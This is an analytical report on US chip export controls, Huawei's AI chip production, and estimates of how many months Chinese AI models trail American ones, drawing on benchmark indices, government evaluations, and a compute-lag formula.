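A chip can do more work when its maker fits more transistors, the tiny switches that carry out calculations, into each square millimetre. TSMC prints its finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML can't sell to China. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet machines and print a fine layer in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

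Defects are especially costly on large chips. If they fall at random, the share of working dies (the separate pieces of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer) is

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area).

In an example from Epoch, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei's 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres and its 950 contains two of about 400, which raises the yield in this example from 18 to 35 per cent. Epoch thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies for this reason, even though they made its newest chip slower at arithmetic than the previous one.

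SMIC should still be able to make enough dies. Patel and colleagues forecast that it would have capacity for several million Ascend chips in 2026. For now, the lithography controls limit the quality of Huawei's chips more than their number. The controls also have gaps, because Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies sell China some older lithography machines and often adopt new American restrictions about six months late or not at all. Chinese factories use the delay to stock up.

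### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the main limit on how many chips Huawei can make. When the United States announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024, it gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. In those weeks Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. They estimate that China accumulated 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of the controls. Its output in 2024 and 2025 therefore depended heavily on foreign parts.

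Epoch expects this stock of memory to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on Chinese producers, led by ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Grunewald and Akula (2026) judge in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that CXMT is three to four years behind the South Korean and American makers. Their best guess was that Chinese companies would make about seven million stacks in 2026, while Patel and colleagues had expected CXMT to make only two million.

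There are signs of an HBM shortage. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to a report by The Information relayed in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026). A Shenzhen broker said the price of one advanced HBM unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei has also told customers that its next leading chip, the 960DT, will rely mostly on restricted memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The 960DT is expected to arrive in early 2027 with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, according to ServerNews' Russian report *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). If the chip does rely mostly on restricted memory, Huawei can make it in quantity only if smugglers supply enough of that memory.

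The equipment controls have done less to restrain CXMT. The United States left the company off the Entity List after Japanese officials lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earns 45 per cent of its revenue in China. According to an analysis that Grunewald and Akula cite, CXMT already has enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The equipment controls may therefore affect Chinese memory production most after that.

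### Packaging and software

Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance between the 950 and the 970, which it expects to release in late 2028. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. The remaining factor of 3.3 must come mostly from putting more silicon into each package. A larger package contains more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, so Nvidia will benefit from the same technique.

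Huawei also connects more chips into a single system, with 8,192 in its newest design compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed, whereas traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system passes through shared links that can become congested. The Huawei system's performance therefore depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers these large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to judge them.

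Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when it could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers. The controls may gradually narrow this gap, because as more Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, they report more faults for Huawei to fix.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Its estimates of Huawei's total output depend mainly on how much memory the company can get.

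| Memory available to Huawei | Year | Output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, including stockpiles | 2026 | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | About 1 million | About 1% |
| Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled | 2028 | About 11 million | About 11% |
| Very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The gap would shrink by 2028, and less of it would come from memory. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for about 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage would fall to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte would rise to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. More memory alone would therefore not be enough for Huawei to catch up.

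Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This could roughly double the number of transistors in the same area without better lithography. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are smaller and run cooler, and plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030. Epoch expects Nvidia to stack more advanced circuits in 2028. China can still import most of the bonding tools it needs for a two-layer chip, so new American controls on them could delay this plan too.

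A September 2025 forecast of Chinese chip production missed Huawei's turn to slower memory. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their estimate that Chinese HBM would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips was about right. But they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models and did not expect Huawei to use it in half its chips. Huawei designed the 950PR, which uses slower memory, for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, where memory speed matters less.

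Other surprises are possible. Huawei will present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, in February 2027, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). A design presented at a conference is still far from mass production. CSIS cites reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has built an extreme ultraviolet machine with the help of former ASML engineers, but Epoch doubts that China will have production machines before 2030. New algorithms could also reduce the need for fast memory, although Nvidia's customers would benefit too.

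### What Chinese chips can already do

China's chips can already train large models, despite these limits. On 30 June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, released LongCat-2.0, which it had trained on more than 50,000 domestic AI chips. It was the largest model yet to complete full training on Chinese-made chips, according to Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the company's technical description, gives the training data as more than 35 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

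6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham (2026) reaches the same figure in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. Meituan says no failure forced it to return to an earlier saved version of the model, which suggests that it ran the cluster well. But it has not published how long the run took or how much of the chips' rated speed it achieved. LongCat also performs below the leading models.

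Meituan did not name the chip maker, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar. If they were 910Bs, many may contain processors made in Taiwan, since TSMC made an estimated two million or more dies of that type for Huawei's shell companies. LongCat would then be better evidence of Chinese engineers' skill in using such chips than of Chinese factories' ability to make them.

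The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 question-and-answer session with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio by modelling how Huawei's chips compare with the GB300, Nvidia's best Blackwell product.

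| Comparison | Huawei chips per Nvidia chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | About 2 | Published specifications |
| Liang's overall comparison | 4 | Leaked transcript |
| Inference | 3–5 | Cunningham's model |
| Training a frontier model | 8–10 | Cunningham's model |

Huawei's chips do better at inference, which depends more on memory speed, than at training, which depends more on arithmetic and the links between chips. By these ratios, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would do the work of 3,200 to 5,300 GB300s in inference but only 1,600 to 2,000 in training. Cunningham concludes that the chips could probably serve all of DeepSeek's current users and handle much of its post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a Huawei system. None of this shows that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for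 V4's main training run.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 generation, available for most of a year, could support the development of a model like Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That would be between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The final training run would take about 49 days on 50,000 of these chips, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. Beijing could give one or two developers enough priority to work at this scale, but that would leave fewer chips for other Chinese companies.

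### Whether Chinese chipmakers would be further ahead without the controls

The controls both help and hurt Chinese chipmakers. Restrictions on Nvidia's sales bring Huawei customers, but restrictions on tools and memory limit what Huawei can make for them. Huawei would therefore benefit most from a ban on Nvidia chips combined with free access to foreign tools and memory.

Patel and colleagues estimated how much the memory controls reduced Huawei's output. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processors it could get. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times Epoch's estimate of Huawei's actual output. But the figure is an upper limit on production, and Huawei might not have found buyers for so many chips. HBM is also scarce worldwide, so Huawei would have had to outbid Nvidia and others for it.

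Without any controls, Huawei would have had much more trouble finding buyers. Nvidia held about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2022, according to Blablová and Rahman, and most developers would probably have stayed with it. Huawei would then have had less money to invest and fewer developers reporting faults in its software. But it could have bought advanced tools and memory legally, and perhaps had TSMC make its chips.

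In 2026, however, a memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make. Extra demand does not raise its output this year, but more foreign memory would. The controls have therefore very probably reduced China's current output of AI chips. On Epoch's forecasts, that should remain true until about 2028, when Huawei's weaker designs and manufacturing start to matter more than its lack of memory.

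The longer-term effect depends on whether Chinese toolmakers can use their protected market to learn to make the most advanced equipment. Their growing sales give them money and experience that they lacked before 2022. If they learn to supply complete production lines for advanced processors and HBM, the United States will lose its main means of limiting China's output, partly because of its own policy. Their rising market share does not yet show that they can do this, because most of the growth is probably in equipment for older chips.

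## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from about five weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. Most researchers measure this capability lag as the time since American models first reached the level Chinese models have just reached. The estimates differ mainly because they use different tests and different methods of converting scores into dates.

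### From test scores to months

A single benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, is a poor guide to progress over several years. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to the maximum. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that Epoch estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. In the standard form of such a model,

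expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises for more capable models. Models can be compared even if they have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding the last day on which the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and American models stayed near that level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its release day, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better Chinese model appeared.

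By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Epoch's data for this estimate end in December 2025, and Epoch had not updated the figure by 30 November 2026.

A newer Epoch analysis, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result is a fair guide to the Chinese lag too. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

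How Epoch measures the lag probably explains part of the difference. Kimi K2.6 was only slightly better than GPT-5, which was more than eight months old by then. But Epoch counts from when Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 and similar models, so it excludes the three months in which those models led.

### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models.

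CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted the fields equally. Its statistical method is a simpler version of Epoch's that estimates a difficulty for each task and uses the same slope for all tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 40 per cent of the time.

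| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
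| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the first three tests. They make up half of the nine tests' total weight because hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark.

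Two of those three, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair or typical. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents developers from training their models on them. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, but it still had to judge which skills matter. Leaving out the unpublished tests would probably reduce the measured lag, but not to zero, because the widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which CAISI took from a platform developed by Arizona State University.

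The mathematics tests, by contrast, could not reveal a large difference in ability, because both models score close to the maximum.

CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on one mathematics competition, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5, but solved only 40 per cent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74 per cent.

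On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while on CAISI's it matched GPT-5. Epoch had placed Kimi K2.6 slightly above GPT-5 that same spring, so CAISI and Epoch may disagree less about how capable Chinese models are than about how to convert that ability into a lag in months.

### The 2.7 per cent gap

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". As of March 2026, the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 2.7 per cent on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Their scores were 1,503 and 1,464.

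The figure is a percentage of an Arena score, not a difference in percentage points on a test. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same gap would be 1.6 per cent. It is more useful to convert the 39 points into the chance that a voter prefers the American model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 per cent.

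Voters see only a small difference between the models because either one can answer many of their questions well. CAISI included tasks that most models fail, which make differences in ability easier to see.

The gap also looks larger when converted into time. The top American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is about five months. The 2.7 per cent gap is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight months, because a model can be several months behind and still give answers that people like almost as much.

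### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 scored 57, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Cross, 2026, *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*). But K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of building web pages.

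Those two American models were 37 and seven days old. Kimi K3 also beat the 49-day-old Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* therefore reported that China had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time.

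Scaling01 used two methods to calculate the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch's ECI. One compares Kimi K3's release date with those of the American models scoring just above and just below it. The other fits a trend line to each country's best models and measures the time between the lines.

| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag between trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
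| Epoch's ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The estimated gap depends more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 is strong at both, but it did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

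Epoch had not yet given Kimi K3 an ECI score, so scaling01 used early test results to estimate it at 155.5, with a 90 per cent range of 153.9 to 158.2. That range is consistent with a lag of roughly three to seven months, based on the scores Epoch had published for American models that spring. Reports of a gap of weeks were reasonable for coding and everyday agent work, but there was only weak evidence of such a small gap in general ability.

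In Moonshot's own results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. None of the benchmarks tested hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's CAISI examined a week after the launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model "significantly below" the best American ones at hacking.

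One test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 turned none of the flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 flaws on average.

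The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. But Kimi K3 did better on both tests than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking.

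This preliminary evaluation covered only hacking, so it does not contradict Kimi K3's coding results. It shows that a model can be weeks behind at building web pages but much further behind at breaking into a network.

### Measurements since October 2026

AISI also tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3 on the same basis. The lag was shorter on brief tasks than on long ones. GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older on 70 short exercises, but on the simulated company network it matched only one nearly seven months older.

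The newest measurement, from 8 December, is of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the model in October and published its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, it performed about as well as an American model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The lag was therefore about four months if measured to the model's release, or five if measured to the publication of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July while both sides improved.

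The match is approximate because AISI made few attempts. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that, on one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

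Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI notes that Mythos 5 represents the frontier of closed models in June 2026 but is not Anthropic's most capable model. Matching Mythos 5 therefore does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with the newest American models.

These results cover only hacking. The general estimates from Epoch, CAISI and scaling01 predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

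### What public comparisons miss

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes withhold them from the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, well above Kimi K3's. Including it would not change how far Kimi K3 trails by the usual measure, because Kimi K3 matches older, weaker American models.

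It does change the estimate of how long China will take to match today's best American model. On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot would reach the level of Mythos Preview in late December 2026, more than eight months after Mythos Preview was announced. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months. American companies' longer safety testing before release can also make their lead look smaller than it is, by about a month in scaling01's rough guess. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would make the true gap smaller.

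Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's general ability if its developer trained it heavily on similar tasks. This may be one reason DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. American companies face the same suspicion. Stanford HAI notes that critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard rankings and of possibly training it on test questions, which Meta disputed. It also cites research showing that extra data from Arena-style votes can raise a model's results on Arena-based tests. Tuning is a less likely explanation for Kimi K3.1 Pro's results, because AISI's three networks were new.

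Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a country's models can serve. Testers run a model on whatever chips are available. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's H200 and B200. A company with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, or give each copy more time to work on a problem.

Chinese models can be cheaper to use than American ones, but their developers may still have too few chips to serve everyone who wants them. At the prices developers advertised, AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet Zhipu had to limit sign-ups for its coding service because it had too few chips to meet demand.

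## How much of the lag the chip controls explain

Chinese AI companies would probably trail American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted, because they have less money. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. To estimate the effect of the controls, researchers have to separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of a shortage of capital and revenue.

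There is no clean comparison for measuring the effect of the controls, because no country closely comparable to China kept its access to US chips. The controls also began weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Epoch AI's measurements of the lag start in 2023, so nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls. Europe offers a loose comparison. The French developer Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips, yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as relatively short of compute. Being allowed to buy chips is of limited help to a company that cannot afford as many as its rivals.

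### A formula for the lag

Suppose an American company trains a leading model today and a Chinese company has only a fraction, 1/R, of its compute. Two things help the Chinese company catch up with that model. Its own compute grows, and better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers combine the two as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the Chinese company reaches the American model's level after

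lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g).

The earlier formula for a delay in compute is the same, except that it left out improvements in software.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplies two numbers for R. It tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cited public reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. As an illustration, take g as 12, with compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Then

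- higher prices alone give ln(1.6) / ln(12) ≈ 0.19 years, or about 2 months;
- lower spending alone gives ln(4) / ln(12) ≈ 0.56 years, or about 7 months;
- both together give ln(6.4) / ln(12) ≈ 0.75 years, or about 9 months.

The fourfold growth in compute is reasonable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The threefold gain in efficiency is harder to defend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) lists three estimates of about three to four times a year, but newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent range from two to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how fast the compute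 needed to match an existing model falls, which is the rate that matters for a follower. It estimates 16 to 60 times a year and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

The table shows how the lag changes with these assumptions. The second row uses the best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a 2025 forecasting post. The last column uses a tenfold gap in compute instead of the AI Futures Project's figures.

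| Yearly growth in compute × efficiency | g | Higher prices | Lower spending | Both | Tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 2.3 months | 6.7 months | 9.0 months | 11.1 months |
| 4.5 × 6.3 | 28 | 1.7 months | 5.0 months | 6.7 months | 8.3 months |
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 1.4 months | 4.3 months | 5.7 months | 7.1 months |
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 4.8 months | 6.0 months |

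Faster progress shortens the lag, but prices account for a quarter of the combined effect at any rate of progress g, because g cancels out when one lag is divided by the other.

The tenfold gap is probably more relevant, because individual companies, not countries, train models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two leading Chinese start-ups, combined. With g at 50, a tenfold gap gives a lag of seven months, which matches the average lag Epoch has measured since 2023. This match only weakly supports the formula, because other combinations of R and g would also give seven months.

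A government can also change R by pooling chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China puts 10 per cent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent. China would then trail by only 3 to 6 months, even though it had only a fifth of America's total compute.

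### Why the price and spending effects overlap

The controls can themselves reduce Chinese spending, so it would be wrong to attribute only the two months to them and the full seven months to China's lack of money. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend less mainly because they cannot get chips to fill new data centres. Chip scarcity can also reduce spending indirectly, because a developer that turns away paying customers has less revenue to show investors, and then less capital for its next cluster.

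The controls would explain about 2 months of the 9-month lag if they caused none of the difference in spending, and the full 9 if they caused all of it. In an intermediate case, Chinese companies would have spent half as much as American ones without the controls, instead of a quarter. The controls would then have reduced Chinese compute by a factor of 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, which corresponds to 5.6 months.

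Much of the spending gap would probably remain without the controls. Chan told the committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and that American AI companies earn far more from their models, most of which customers must pay to use. Chinese developers give many of their best models away. AI companies' own budgets are also growing quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A Chinese start-up would struggle to afford that much computing even at American prices.

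The price estimate is uncertain too. The AI Futures Project notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's equivalent for the same performance, which might double the manufacturing cost. If the price of compute doubled, the first figure would rise from 2.3 to 3.3 months. An average price is also a poor measure of the constraint on a company that cannot get enough chips at any price. Beijing causes some of the scarcity itself by limiting how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy.

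### What Chinese developers say

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is strong testimony about DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer finances, but weaker evidence about start-ups that depend on outside investors.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American developers had between ten and 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and were putting much of it into research on the next generation of models. Chinese developers were already using most of theirs to serve users. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three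 to five years at under 20 per cent. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful but thought Chinese researchers also needed to take more risks, which more chips would not directly bring about.

Technical reports are more useful here than statements by executives, who have reasons to blame a foreign government for their companies' weaknesses, because the reports connect the compute shortage to a particular weakness. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations), and that DeepSeek planned to use more compute in the first stage of training. The company did so for V4 Pro, which significantly narrowed the gap in knowledge with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not close it, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek also changed the model's design and data, so the extra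 compute may not explain all of the improvement.

DeepSeek's training runs have also grown more slowly than the frontier. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

V3 (December 2024): 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V4 Pro (spring 2026): 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's training compute tripled in about 16 months. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch reports for frontier models, it would have grown more than eightfold. The calculation leaves out experiments and post-training, and DeepSeek may have preferred a smaller run, but a chip shortage would produce this kind of slow growth.

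### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek's earlier models became the best-known evidence that the controls had failed. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China under the 2022 rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many, and performed comparably to V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

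The low cost was plausible for a model of V3's design, which uses only part of its network for each token and so needs less computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek had found a more efficient design, but the usual relationship between compute and performance still held, and more compute would have produced a better model.

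The $5.6 million also covers only the training run. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put DeepSeek's real cost closer to $1.6 billion. That is nearly 290 times the cost of V3's run, so it must include much more than one model. The group attributes DeepSeek's success to the large number of chips it bought just before the controls took full effect. V3 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was too weak, since the H800 matched the H100's computing speed for AI work. It is much weaker evidence about the rules in force since October 2023.

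R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, is harder to fit into the formula. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that OpenAI's o1, a similar model, took ten times as many. With g at 12, a tenfold gap implies a lag of 11 months, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve by working through a problem at length, other developers knew what to aim for. A follower can catch up unusually fast after a breakthrough like this, before the leader has applied much compute to it. The AI Futures Project says Western models released around the same time as R1 probably offered better performance for their price.

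### Turned-away customers and late models

Kimi K3 showed the difference between building a strong model and having enough chips to serve it. Three days after announcing the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its capacity. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, adds that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen in batches. The pause alone would be weak evidence of a chip shortage, since a sudden rush can overwhelm any company, but Zhipu had also rationed sign-ups.

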